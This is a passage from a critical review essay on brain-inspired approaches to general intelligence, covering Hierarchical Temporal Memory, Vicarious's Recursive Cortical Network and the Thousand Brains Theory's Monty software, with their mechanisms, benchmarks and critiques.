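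This is a convincing defence of the research but a retreat from Markram's original claim, since a tool for studying the brain doesn't have to be intelligent. None of these failures refutes the argument that, in principle, a copy should work if scale separation holds and someone measures the right things. Small animals are the sensible place to test this, and Zanichelli and colleagues recommend gathering complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then seeing which details a model can do without.

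The worm *C. elegans* gives some idea of how long this could take. It has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Four decades later, models of the worm reproduce a few specific behaviours, and the best recordings cover about half of its neurons at once.

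## Hierarchical Temporal Memory and the idea of one cortical algorithm

Detailed simulation tries to produce intelligence without first explaining it. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, wanted the explanation first. He set out to discover what the cortex computes, write it down as an algorithm, and leave out any biology the algorithm didn't need. Numenta, the company he co-founded in 2005, called the result Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM). The argument that this could lead to AGI has three steps:

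1. **The cortex looks much the same everywhere.** In a 1978 essay, Mountcastle argued that the areas for vision, touch and movement all consist of the same repeated unit. They do different jobs mainly because they have different inputs and outputs.
2. **The repeated unit therefore runs one algorithm**, whether its signals come from the eyes, the ears or other parts of the cortex.
3. **Finding that algorithm is the way to build general intelligence.** Hawkins made this case in *On Intelligence*, a 2004 book he wrote with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee.

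Hawkins thought the algorithm was a form of prediction from memory. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) describes his proposal that the cortex is a hierarchy of regions that learn sequences of patterns and use them to predict the next input. While its predictions hold, a region sends a steady pattern up the hierarchy, in effect a name for the whole sequence. Numenta's marketing was less cautious about how much had been established. *Science of Anomaly Detection*, a white paper for customers, states that the cortex uses the same learning principles for vision, hearing, touch, movement, language and planning, and that "HTM algorithms are neocortical algorithms".

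### Does one structure imply one algorithm?

The cortex is only partly uniform. Its areas differ in their cells as well as in the thickness of their layers. In macaque monkeys, an excitatory neuron in the prefrontal cortex can have more than ten times as many of the small spines that receive synapses as one in the primary visual cortex. In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*, Hawkins and Ahmad (2015) propose that each layer runs a variation of a common algorithm, which allows for such differences. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any anatomical difference could count as a variation.

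The idea that the column itself has a function is more doubtful. In 2005, fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts, came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Part of the reason is that columns differ between animals. In many species, the visual cortex contains alternating columns for the left and right eyes. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* notes that tree shrews lack these columns and that in squirrel monkeys they vary widely, even within one animal. Dale Purves and colleagues, quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*, concluded that columnar patterns are an "incidental consequence of the rules of synapse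 formation".

Minicolumns don't solve the problem, because about 90% of the synapses in one set of measurements connected with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn, according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*. Some researchers still defend the column. *Columnar connectome* cites many studies, mostly of the visual cortex of monkeys, in which the neurons of a column share a preference and respond together, but a shared preference doesn't show that the column is a unit of computation.

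These criticisms weaken the case for the column more than the case for HTM. Hawkins and Ahmad say that their model needs only small groups of cells that respond to the same input and inhibit one another, and that these groups needn't be columns.

The best evidence for a shared algorithm comes from ferrets. In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex therefore received visual signals as it developed. Many of its neurons came to respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation, and they formed a map like the one in normal visual cortex, but less orderly. In a companion study, the group rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light shown to the normal side. When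 the group then showed a light only to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. Their vision through the rewired side was less sharp than normal.

*Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) cites the ferret work, and a study in which reading Braille activated the visual cortex of blind people, as evidence that one region can serve different purposes. The experiments show that input shapes much of what a cortical area becomes, but not that it shapes everything, since the rewired ferrets had poorer maps and eyesight than normal ferrets. They also compare only sensory areas with each other, so they don't test whether a planning area works the same way, and they don't identify the shared algorithm.

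The argument that this algorithm would lead to general intelligence is weaker still. A mouse also has a six-layered cortex, so if all cortex runs the same algorithm, the algorithm alone doesn't produce human abilities. Hawkins answered that people have much more cortex. But people also have a hippocampus, which forms new memories, and basal ganglia, which help select actions, and nobody knows how much general intelligence depends on them. Crows and parrots solve difficult problems without a six-layered cortex. Anatomy can't settle these questions, so a working system is the better test.

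### How HTM learns a sequence

HTM takes in a stream of data one item at a time and predicts the next one. An encoder first turns each item into a row of bits. For a number, it switches on a block of neighbouring bits whose position depends on the value, so close values share many active bits and distant ones share none.

The next stage, the spatial pooler, converts this row into a sparse distributed representation, a long binary vector with few active bits. The pooler has 2,048 columns, each linked to a random half of the input bits. Every column counts the active bits it receives, and the 40 or so with the highest counts (the top 2%) become active. HTM's "columns" are far smaller than the ones Mountcastle recorded from. Each corresponds to one layer of a minicolumn and contains 32 cells.

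The cells within each column represent the context of an input. For example, when HTM learns the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, the letter C activates the same columns in both, but D follows in one case and Y in the other. HTM distinguishes the two cases by using different cells within those columns, one set for "C after A-B" and another for "C after X-B".

Each cell has up to 128 dendritic segments, which are lists of connections from other cells. When enough of the cells on any one list are active together, the cell goes into a predictive state: it expects to fire next but doesn't fire yet. For cell $i$ of column $j$ at time $t$, the rule is

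$$\pi_{ij}^{t} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \lVert \tilde{D}_{ij}^{d} \circ A^{t} \rVert_1 > \theta \ \text{ for some segment } d, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$A^t$ marks the cells that are active now and $\tilde{D}_{ij}^{d}$ marks the cells connected to segment $d$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the number of active connections. Cui and colleagues set the threshold $\theta$ at 15. This rule is based on the dendrites of real neurons, where roughly eight to twenty neighbouring synapses can together raise the cell's voltage without making it fire.

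When the next item arrives, the spatial pooler again selects about 40 columns. If a selected column contains cells in the predictive state, only those cells fire, and they inhibit the rest of the column. If it contains none, all 32 of its cells fire, which is called bursting. A completely unexpected input therefore activates about 1,280 cells, while a correctly predicted one may activate only 40. If HTM receives B-C with nothing before it, the B columns burst, the cells for both versions of C become active, and HTM predicts both D and Y.

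Learning changes the connections. Each potential synapse has a permanence between 0 and 1 and carries a signal only above 0.5. After a correct prediction, HTM updates the segment responsible:

$$\Delta D_{ij}^{d} = p^{+}\,\dot{D}_{ij}^{d} \circ A^{t-1} - p^{-}\,\dot{D}_{ij}^{d} \circ (1 - A^{t-1})$$

$\dot{D}_{ij}^{d}$ marks all the segment's potential synapses. A synapse gains $p^+$ if its source cell was active just before, and loses $p^-$ otherwise. Both values were 0.1 in Cui and colleagues' tests. When a column bursts, HTM picks the cell whose segment came closest to matching and strengthens that segment, or grows a new one. New synapses start at 0.21, so they need three reinforcements before they work. When a segment predicts wrongly, the synapses that contributed to the prediction lose 0.01.

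This learning is local, meaning that each change depends only on the segment, its cell and the cells connected to it. Backpropagation, the standard training method of deep learning, instead calculates the error at the network's output and how much every weight contributed to it. HTM also learns from each item once, as it arrives, without storing a training set.

HTM neurons are more biologically realistic than LIF neurons in that they have dendrites. But they are either on or off, and time advances in steps, so the model has no membrane voltage or spike timing.

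### Why sparse patterns rarely collide

HTM recognises patterns from partial matches, which would be useless if unrelated patterns often matched by accident. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) calculates how often this happens. If vectors have 2,048 bits with 40 active, and two vectors match when they share at least 20 active bits, a stored pattern can still be recognised after half its active bits change.

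To find the chance that a random vector matches the stored one, count the vectors that share exactly $b$ active bits with it. There are $\binom{40}{b}$ ways to choose the shared bits and $\binom{2008}{40-b}$ ways to place the remaining ones among the 2,008 positions where the stored vector is inactive. Adding up the cases from 20 to 40 and dividing by the number of possible vectors gives

$$P = \frac{\sum_{b=20}^{40} \binom{40}{b}\binom{2008}{40-b}}{\binom{2048}{40}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-26}$$

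The chance of a false match is so small because two random vectors of this kind share only 0.78 active bits on average ($40 \times 40 / 2048$). With smaller vectors of 1,024 bits, 4 of them active, and a threshold of 2, the system tolerates the same proportion of noise, but the chance rises to one in 14,587.

The same property lets HTM hold several predictions at once by superimposing their patterns. Ahmad and Hawkins calculated the chance of a false match for a vector of 65,536 bits, one for each cell in a standard network, with 40 active bits per pattern and a threshold of 28. The chance is about 5 in $10^{28}$ with 80 patterns superimposed and about one in 37,000 with 600. With 1,000, a false match is practically certain.

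These figures apply to random patterns, but real inputs aren't random, and encoders are designed to give similar inputs overlapping patterns, so errors will be more common in practice. The mathematics shows that the format has a large capacity and tolerates noise, but experiments are needed to show whether HTM learns anything useful with it.

### Forecasting taxi demand

HTM worked as designed on artificial sequences. Cui and colleagues mixed repeated sequences with random symbols and tested how well several systems predicted each sequence's last element. HTM reached perfect accuracy, as did a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an ANN with internal gates that control what it remembers, when the researchers periodically retrained it on a long enough stretch of past data. When they swapped the sequences' endings, HTM recovered much faster than this LSTM, though an LSTM that learned continuously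 also recovered quickly. HTM kept its accuracy after losing up to 30% of its cells.

HTM was weaker when noise fell inside a sequence. One random symbol could wipe out the context, and accuracy dropped to about 50%. On a test of learning a simple artificial grammar, HTM scored 98.4% and the LSTM 100%.

The real-world test used New York taxi records of passenger counts in half-hour intervals. Each system forecast demand two and a half hours ahead. HTM received the count, the time of day and the day of the week, and kept the settings from the artificial task. The researchers tuned the LSTM by hand and retrained it every week on the last 1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 records. HTM and the LSTM had similar errors, and both did much better than three other methods. Cui and colleagues then altered the data from 1 April onwards, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20% and raising late-evening traffic by 20%.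 HTM's error returned to its earlier level in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

This was a respectable result, but all three researchers worked at Numenta, and their LSTM had only 20 memory cells. Struye and Latré (2020), in *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, repeated the comparison at the University of Antwerp with more thorough tuning. The LSTM and a simpler variant, the gated recurrent unit, beat HTM by more than 30% and ran faster. The LSTM also learned daily and weekly patterns from the raw counts, while HTM needed explicit timestamps to find them.

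Struye and Latré also found that the parts of each system that handle time did not improve its accuracy. Plain networks with no memory of earlier inputs did as well or better. This undermines the taxi data as a test of any sequence learner, including the LSTM. The finding is worse for HTM because its cells that predict through their dendrites, which handle time, are the part Numenta took most directly from the cortex.

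### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta's main commercial use for HTM was detecting anomalies, such as a failing machine or a misbehaving server. HTM predicts the next value in a data stream, measures the prediction error, and raises an alarm when its errors are unusually large for that stream. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark to compare HTM with other detectors. The benchmark has 58 data files with about 366,000 readings from sources including servers, industrial sensors and social media. People marked the anomalies by hand.

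A detector can learn from the first 15% of each file without penalty. After that, it earns points for an alarm within a window around each anomaly, with more points for an earlier alarm, and loses points for false alarms and missed anomalies. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Two other scoring profiles set heavier penalties, one for false alarms and one for misses.

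| Detector | Standard score | Heavier penalty for false alarms | Heavier penalty for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM | 64.7 | 56.5 | 69.3 |
| Twitter's detector | 47.1 | 33.6 | 53.5 |
| Etsy's Skyline | 35.7 | 27.1 | 44.5 |
| Random alarms | 16.8 | 5.8 | 25.9 |

In one file of data from a large industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that came before a catastrophic failure. But the benchmark somewhat inflates every detector's score, because it sets each alarm threshold using the same data it uses for scoring. This is why random alarms score 16.8 points. A later version of HTM scored about 70, as did CAD OSE, a rival detector that did better when the benchmark penalized false alarms more heavily.

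An outside programmer then tested which parts of HTM contributed to its benchmark score. fxai's *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016) describes a version that remembers only the previous input, so it can't distinguish "C after A-B" from "C after X-B". This version scored 64.6, while Numenta's system at the time scored 65.3. In related tests, restoring the usual 32 cells per column lowered the standard score by 2.6 points, and removing the timestamps lowered it by 3.8. The programmer warned that his own implementation of HTM might contain subtle faults, but the Antwerp researchers, who used different code and tasks, also found no benefit from HTM's memory for longer sequences.

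Other critics objected to the benchmark itself. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) report that a single line of simple code can solve most of its examples. They also found errors in the labels. The benchmark's taxi file marks five anomalies, but the one attributed to the New York marathon was really caused by the clocks changing that day. At least seven equally unusual events, including Independence Day and the protests over the death of Eric Garner, have no label, so a detector that found them would lose points for false alarms. Wu and Keogh advised researchers to abandon the benchmark, along with three other popular collections.

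HTM's supporters can fairly reply that a person had to write each of those single lines for a particular file, while HTM ran on all of them unaided. But simple automatic methods also do well. In *Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Freeman, Merriman and colleagues tested HTM and eleven other methods on data with seasonal patterns. A detector that compares each reading with the recent average and spread ranked in the top three on two standard measures. They also found that Numenta's scoring rewards early alarms so strongly that a method can score well despite many false alarms. One method came first under Numenta's rules and eleventh under another measure. Researchers have since built cleaner tests, including TSB-AD, which *PaAno* (2026) uses to evaluate a new detector.

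HTM was therefore a competent detector, but the benchmark is poor evidence that it was better than simple statistics. Even a perfect score would have shown little about general intelligence, because every file is a stream of single numbers. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether HTM could handle speech or video.

### Vicarious and the Recursive Cortical Network

Dileep George, who co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, left in 2010 to start Vicarious, a company with similar aims. Its best-known system, the Recursive Cortical Network, recognises shapes. George and his colleagues described it in *Science* in 2017 and tested it mainly on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots.

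The network contains a model of how letters produce an image, and it reads by running that model in reverse. It represents an object's outline separately from its surface, a division the team took from research on the visual cortex. Short edges combine into corners and curves, which combine into letters. Each part can shift a little, but sideways connections make neighbouring parts shift together, so an outline can bend without breaking. To read an image, the network first makes a quick upward pass to propose letters that might be present. A downward pass then works out which edges each candidate would explain, and the network chooses the set of letters that best explains the whole image. This lets it separate letters that touch or overlap.

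The network solved 66.6% of the CAPTCHAs from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time. The network also needed only a handful of clean examples of each letter. A conventional network trained on millions of CAPTCHAs was more accurate, at about 90%, but its accuracy dropped to 38% when the team widened the spacing between letters by 15%.

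This is better evidence for borrowing from the brain than anything HTM produced, because the borrowed structure plausibly explains both the small training set and the tolerance of new spacing. It doesn't support the idea of one cortical algorithm, though, because the assumptions about outlines and surfaces are specific to vision and don't help with understanding a sentence or planning a journey.

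The two systems also show a problem with deriving an algorithm from anatomy, which is that the anatomy was compatible with both and so does not determine which algorithm to build. Hawkins and George worked together, studied the same cortex and believed in a common algorithm. Yet Hawkins ended up with binary cells that learn sequences through local updates, and George with a probabilistic model for interpreting images.

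### What became of the two companies

Vicarious turned from general intelligence to robots for warehouses and factories. It raised about $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought it in 2022 for a reported $100 million. George and some of the researchers moved to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

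Numenta stopped developing HTM and left volunteers to maintain a successor to its code. The company kept the idea of sparsity and applied it to the conventional networks that HTM was supposed to improve on. In a sparse network, most weights are zero and few units are active at once, so suitable hardware can skip most of the arithmetic. In 2020 Numenta reported that a sparse network for recognising spoken words ran more than 50 times faster than the ordinary version on programmable chips, with similar accuracy. It later sold software for running language models faster on standard processors. Unlike HTM, these networks learn by backpropagation and have no predictive cells or bursting columns. Hawkins continued to look for the cortical algorithm, and his next theory led to Monty.

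## The Thousand Brains Theory and its software, Monty

HTM predicted the next item in a stream of data but did not account for movement. When people run a finger over a mug, what they expect to feel next depends on where the finger is going. Hawkins concluded that the cortex must track where on an object each patch of skin or retina is sensing. He and four colleagues made this the basis of the Thousand Brains Theory, which they published in 2019.

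Monty is the first software to implement the theory. The non-profit Thousand Brains Project develops it as open-source code. The project named it after Mountcastle, whose hypothesis of a repeated cortical unit underlies both HTM and the new theory.

### Whole objects in every column

According to the theory, each cortical column receives two kinds of input: what its patch of skin or retina senses, and how that patch is moving. The column combines the two in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to an object, and stores the object's features there by location. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, assign the work to particular layers:

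- Layer 4 receives the sensed feature, such as a curved edge.
- Layer 6 represents the sensor's location on the object and updates it after each movement. This updating is called path integration, and it resembles the way a navigator works out a ship's position from its speed and heading.
- Layer 3 represents the object, and its activity stays the same while the activity in the other two layers changes.

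A column with input from one fingertip can therefore learn the shape of a whole mug, although the fingertip touches only a small part at a time. Many other columns learn models of the same mug by touch or sight, which explains the theory's name.

A single column usually needs several movements to identify an object, but columns can identify it sooner together through what the theory calls voting. Long-range connections link layer 3 cells in different columns that represent the same object. If three fingers rest on a mug and each column's input fits several objects, these connections favour the objects that fit all three inputs. According to the theory, voting is why people can often recognise something in one grasp or glance.

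In the Thousand Brains Theory, columns recognise whole objects even in the first visual areas. Most accounts of vision hold instead that the first areas detect edges, later areas combine edges into shapes, and only the last areas recognise whole objects. The theory therefore left the connections up and down the hierarchy without an obvious purpose. The 2025 paper proposes that they are used to learn objects that contain other objects.

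When a mug has a logo on it, a column in a lower region recognises the logo while a column in a higher region, sensing the same spot, recognises the mug. The lower column sends up only the logo's identity, and the higher column sends back the location on the logo that should appear at that point on the mug. The columns learn the link between logo and mug one location at a time, so they can handle a logo that bends in the middle, which no single position, angle and size could describe. Hawkins and his co-authors also propose that the thalamus rotates incoming signals to fit the object's reference frame, which would help explain why people can read with their heads tilted.

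### What neuroscientists have found

The theory requires neurons that represent location, like the "grid cells" in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, which track an animal's position in its surroundings. It predicts similar cells in layer 6 of every column. Several studies have found grid-like activity in other parts of the cortex. In the most relevant one, from 2025, people learned where coloured circles lay within a larger object, and activity in their parietal cortex showed a grid-like code for those positions. But the study didn't establish which layer the activity came from, and it can't show that columns everywhere do the same. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no conclusive evidence" of object-based reference frames in all columns.

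The claim about whole objects in the first visual areas is also unsettled. Researchers can decode complex objects from activity there, but they often attribute this to signals returning from higher areas. Hawkins and colleagues point to border ownership cells, whose response to an edge depends on which side belongs to an object. These cells respond too quickly for signals from higher areas to be the cause. That is a fair point, but telling which side of an edge belongs to an object is much simpler than recognising a whole object such as a mug.

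The main argument for the theory is that brains predict what they will sense after a movement, which would be hard without keeping track of location. This argument is persuasive about the brain as a whole, but it doesn't show that each column tracks location separately. Hawkins and colleagues also say that failing to find grid cells in the cortex would not disprove their main ideas, because columns might track location another way. Other predictions are easier to test. For example, when a familiar object turns, a border ownership cell should keep firing even though the angle of the edge on the retina has changed.

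### How Monty tells a mug from a soup can

Monty copies the theory's division of labour but not its neurons, so it has no spikes, dendrites or cortical layers. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) write in *Thousand-Brains Systems* that their results do not focus on biological realism "at an implementation level". Monty's counterpart to a cortical column is a learning module, a program that stores points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates.

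A sensor module supplies the learning module with data. It examines a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, with colour and depth, and sends a message about the point at its centre:

$$\phi_t = \{x_t,\ R_t,\ n_t\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the point's location in space. $R_t$ is the surface's orientation, given by the direction it faces and the directions in which it curves most and least. $n_t$ holds other features, such as colour and the amount of curvature.

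To teach Monty an object, the researchers give it the object's identity and rotation, and a sensor scans the surface. The learning module converts each message it receives into the object's own coordinates and stores it as a point, which takes only one observation. Its model of a mug is therefore a cloud of points.

Suppose Monty has learned to recognize a mug and a soup can of similar width, and its sensor lands on the curved side of the mug. It then identifies the mug as follows.

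1. **Hypotheses.** The sensor could be at any stored point on either object. For each point $i$, Monty works out how the object would have to be turned for the stored surface orientation $S_i$ to match the sensed one. That rotation is $Q_k = R_0 S_i^{-1}$. A hypothesis $k$ consists of an object, a rotation, a location and an evidence score. Monty calculates rotations instead of choosing from those it saw in training, so it can recognise objects at new angles. Where the surface is flat, several rotations fit and each becomes a separate hypothesis.
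2. **Path integration.** The sensor moves, and Monty updates the location $\ell_k$ in every hypothesis:

$$\ell_{k,t} = \ell_{k,t-1} + Q_k^{-1}(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

If the sensor moves four centimetres to the right, it should be further round the side, perhaps at the handle, under the hypothesis that the mug is upright, but nearer the rim or the base under the hypothesis that the mug is lying down.

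3. **Evidence.** Monty compares the new observation with stored points near each hypothesised location. A matching surface orientation raises the evidence score and a mismatch lowers it. A matching colour can also raise the score, but a wrong colour can't lower it. When the sensor reaches the handle, the soup-can hypotheses lose evidence, because the can has no such surface.
4. **Voting.** If Monty has several learning modules, they share their best hypotheses, adjusted for the distance between their sensors. If one module's hypothesis puts its sensor on the rim, that implies a particular location for a second sensor lower down. The second module adds evidence to any of its hypotheses that agree. The modules must therefore agree about where the mug is and how it is turned, as well as that it is a mug.
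5. **The next movement.** Monty overlays the models for its two leading hypotheses and looks for the place where they differ most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ \min_j\ \lVert a_i - b_j \rVert$$

The points $a_i$ belong to the leading object, here the mug, and $b_j$ to the can. The side walls nearly coincide, but the handle sticks out, so the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can is on the handle. In simulation, the sensor jumps directly to that point.

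Monty repeats the cycle until one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin or it reaches a limit, usually 500 steps. A plain cylinder looks the same however far it turns about its axis, so Monty may never be able to tell some hypotheses apart. If those hypotheses all concern the same object and the set of them barely changes for about five steps, Monty reports the rotations as symmetric and stops.

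Robots use a similar method, called a particle filter, to find their position in a building. They keep many estimates and discard those that do not fit their sensor readings. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and cite a humanoid robot that, in 2014, used a particle filter to recognise objects in its hand. Monty adds precise locations on a three-dimensional surface, the ability to handle rotations it has never seen, and voting. Still, roboticists developed the core of the method without a theory of cortical columns, so Monty's success is only weak evidence for that theory.

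### Results on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on the 77 objects of the YCB dataset, a standard collection of household items used in robotics research. Monty learned each object at 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. The researchers then presented the objects one at a time.

| Test condition | Correctly identified | Median rotation error |
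|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Rotations from training, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with sensor noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations and noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise typically shifted each sensed location by about two millimetres and each surface orientation by about two degrees. The score with uniform colour is impressive, because people would also struggle to tell some of these objects apart without their labels. It shows that Monty relies mainly on shape, whereas deep networks tend to rely on texture. However, this preference comes from Monty's designers rather than from learning, because they wrote an evidence rule that penalises a wrong shape but not a wrong colour.

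The rotation errors depend partly on how the researchers scored symmetric objects. When Monty reports several equivalent rotations, the error is the distance from the correct rotation to the nearest of them. This is reasonable for a plain can, and the researchers checked that the rotations Monty reported as equivalent produced nearly identical shapes.

In tests of different movement strategies, Monty reached a confident answer more often and in fewer steps when its sensor followed the surface like a finger and traced prominent curves than when the sensor moved at random from a fixed viewpoint. Adding movements chosen to compare the two leading hypotheses raised accuracy only from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

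Voting had a larger effect on speed. Systems with more learning modules needed far fewer steps and were about as accurate. But some of this speed-up would occur without voting, because each run ended once two modules reached an answer. The two fastest of eight modules will usually finish sooner than both modules in a pair. Only a comparison with voting switched off would separate the two effects.

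### Monty against vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that process an image as a grid of small patches. They trained one from scratch on the household objects. Another had already been trained on 14 million photographs, and they fine-tuned it on the same objects. Each transformer received 1,078 images with depth, one of each object at each of the 14 rotations. To make the comparison fairer, they fixed Monty's viewpoint and switched off its hypothesis-testing movements. They tested all the systems on five new rotations of each object.

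After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% correctly, compared with about 30% for the transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views, Monty identified 88% correctly but had a mean rotation error of 46 degrees, so some of its rotation estimates were badly wrong. The pre-trained transformer identified objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging rotation. When its training data had fewer than 32 rotations per object, the researchers often couldn't find settings that reduced its rotation error.

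Monty was also far better at continual learning, which means adding new knowledge without losing the old. The researchers taught each system the 77 objects one after another and repeatedly tested it on all the objects it had learned so far. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly. The pre-trained transformer showed catastrophic forgetting because learning each new object changed the weights it needed for earlier ones.

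The largest gap was in computation. The researchers estimate that training the pre-trained transformer took 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. Almost all of them came from pre-training, in which the network went through the 14 million photographs 90 times. Pre-training happens only once, and the resulting network can serve many other tasks. By the same method, the researchers estimate that fine-tuning alone took about 11,000 times as many operations as Monty's training, and that training the transformer from scratch took about 34,000 times as many.

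The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more careful and says that its main purpose is not to argue that Monty is superior to all learning systems. The caution is justified because several features of the comparison favour Monty.

One is geometry. Both kinds of system receive depth, but Monty's sensor module also calculates the orientation and curvature of the surface and places every point in three-dimensional space. The simulator supplies these positions with high precision, according to the project forum thread *Help with space and poses*. A transformer has to learn from its training images what depth implies about shape. Both systems also receive the true identity and rotation of each training object. Monty uses the rotation to assemble its views into one three-dimensional model, whereas the transformer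 is only trained to predict it. Monty's ability to handle new rotations therefore depends heavily on geometry that its designers programmed.

Another is the amount of data, since deep networks normally need far more than 1,078 images. Engineers would usually add altered copies of each image, or render more from the objects' digital models. Leadholm and colleagues ruled out altered copies so that both systems would learn from the same views. This is a sensible way to test learning from little data, but it doesn't show how well a transformer could do on the task.

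The test of forgetting has a similar weakness. The researchers tell Monty which object it is studying, and it stores each object in a separate model, so learning a new object can't overwrite an old one. A program that stored labelled images and looked up the closest match wouldn't forget either. The transformer had to learn new objects without seeing earlier ones again, although replaying a few old examples is a common remedy for forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues reply that extra storage doesn't explain Monty's result, since its models contain about 4 million parameters and the transformer has 86 million. They also cite an earlier reference-frame model that resisted forgetting with a fixed capacity. This is a good answer to the objection about storage, but it doesn't address the labels Monty was given.

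The results show that a system with built-in geometry can learn shapes from a few views with very little computation, which would be useful to a robot that encounters an unfamiliar object, but they don't establish that the advantage comes from imitating cortical columns. Testing that would require comparing it with a system that receives the same surface measurements but isn't modeled on the cortex, such as an ordinary particle filter.

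Monty's low computing needs may also be hard to maintain as it learns more objects. It forms hypotheses about every object it has learned, so the computation needed for recognition rises in proportion to the number of objects. At that rate, each recognition would take about a thousand times as much computation with 77,000 learned objects as with 77. Leadholm and colleagues hope to reduce the computation by merging similar models and reusing shared parts.

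### Specialist systems on the same objects

Engineers have long worked on pose estimation, the task of finding an object's position and rotation. BOP, a public benchmark for this task, includes real video frames of cluttered scenes containing 21 of the YCB objects. Its main score, average recall, is the proportion of poses a system gets right, averaged over several error measures and tolerances. On these objects, SCFlow scored 0.938 in December 2024 and Flose scored 0.929 in March 2026, both using colour and depth. PoseDETR, a much faster system from January 2026 that uses only colour, scored 0.679.

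These figures aren't directly comparable with Monty's. The specialist systems are given accurate digital models of the objects, are told which ones are in the image, and usually train on thousands of rendered scenes. Monty builds its own models and identifies each object from among 77. But the specialist systems also handle images from real cameras and objects that partly hide one another, and Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on neither. The argument for Monty is therefore that it needs little data and computation, since it has not been shown to match the specialist systems' accuracy in real scenes.

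### Parts, scenes and real sensors

Monty's published tests used rigid objects presented one at a time. The project has since turned to compositional objects, which contain other objects as parts. The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes a first set of test objects with logos on their surfaces. The team plans harder tests, such as table settings that combine familiar cutlery and plates in new arrangements.

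Monty's ability to generalise "is not great" on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Evaluate on Omniglot Dataset*. Monty has been storing each character as one rigid shape, but people write the same character in different ways. The team expects better results once one learning module recognises the strokes and another learns how they fit together.

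Progress on compositional objects has been slow to reach publication. At a January 2026 meeting, recorded as Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), the team discussed whether to write a paper on the subject or spend the time developing Monty. The project's documentation tracks Monty's performance on the logo dataset, but when Hawkins and colleagues revised their theory paper in August 2026, they still listed the learning of compositional objects among the ideas they had not tested in computational models. This is a serious gap in the case for this route to AGI, because general intelligence depends heavily on combining familiar things in new ways.

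Work on scenes with several objects is at a similarly early stage. In March 2026 the Thousand Brains Project presented an approach called burst sampling.

At the project's 2025 hackathon, teams also tried Monty with real sensors, using a LEGO robot, a small drone and a handheld ultrasound probe. The Thousand Brains Project's *Robot Hackathon Presentations and Results* reports that the LEGO robot won, and that this was the first time Monty had moved its own sensors in the real world. The ultrasound team attached a tracker to the probe so that Monty would receive the probe's movements along with its images.

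Ultrasound is a good test of the theory because a single image shows only a slice of the body, and the operator has to move the probe to understand the whole. The project's researchers returned to it in April 2026. The Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Monty's Performance on Ultrasound* still describes strong performance from limited training data as a "major open challenge" for machine learning. The hackathon showed that Monty can work with physical sensors, but its detailed scores still come from simulation.

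### Language and abstract thought

The Thousand Brains Theory proposes that the cortex stores abstract ideas, including those of mathematics and society, in reference frames, as it does household objects. In *Abstract Concept in Monty*, a 2025 discussion on the project's forum, Avinash asked how Monty could learn a paragraph of a book. Viviane Clay, who helped design Monty, replied that the team had not implemented or tested anything related to language and that its ideas were "mostly still speculative".

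Clay expects Monty to learn about physical objects first and then attach words to its models of them, as young children do. For the sentence "The cup is on the table", low-level modules would recognise strokes, and others would combine them into letters and words. The words would then activate models of a cup and a table, and "on" would specify how to arrange them. The plan is coherent, at least for concrete sentences, but it depends on Monty's compositional learning, which is still in development.

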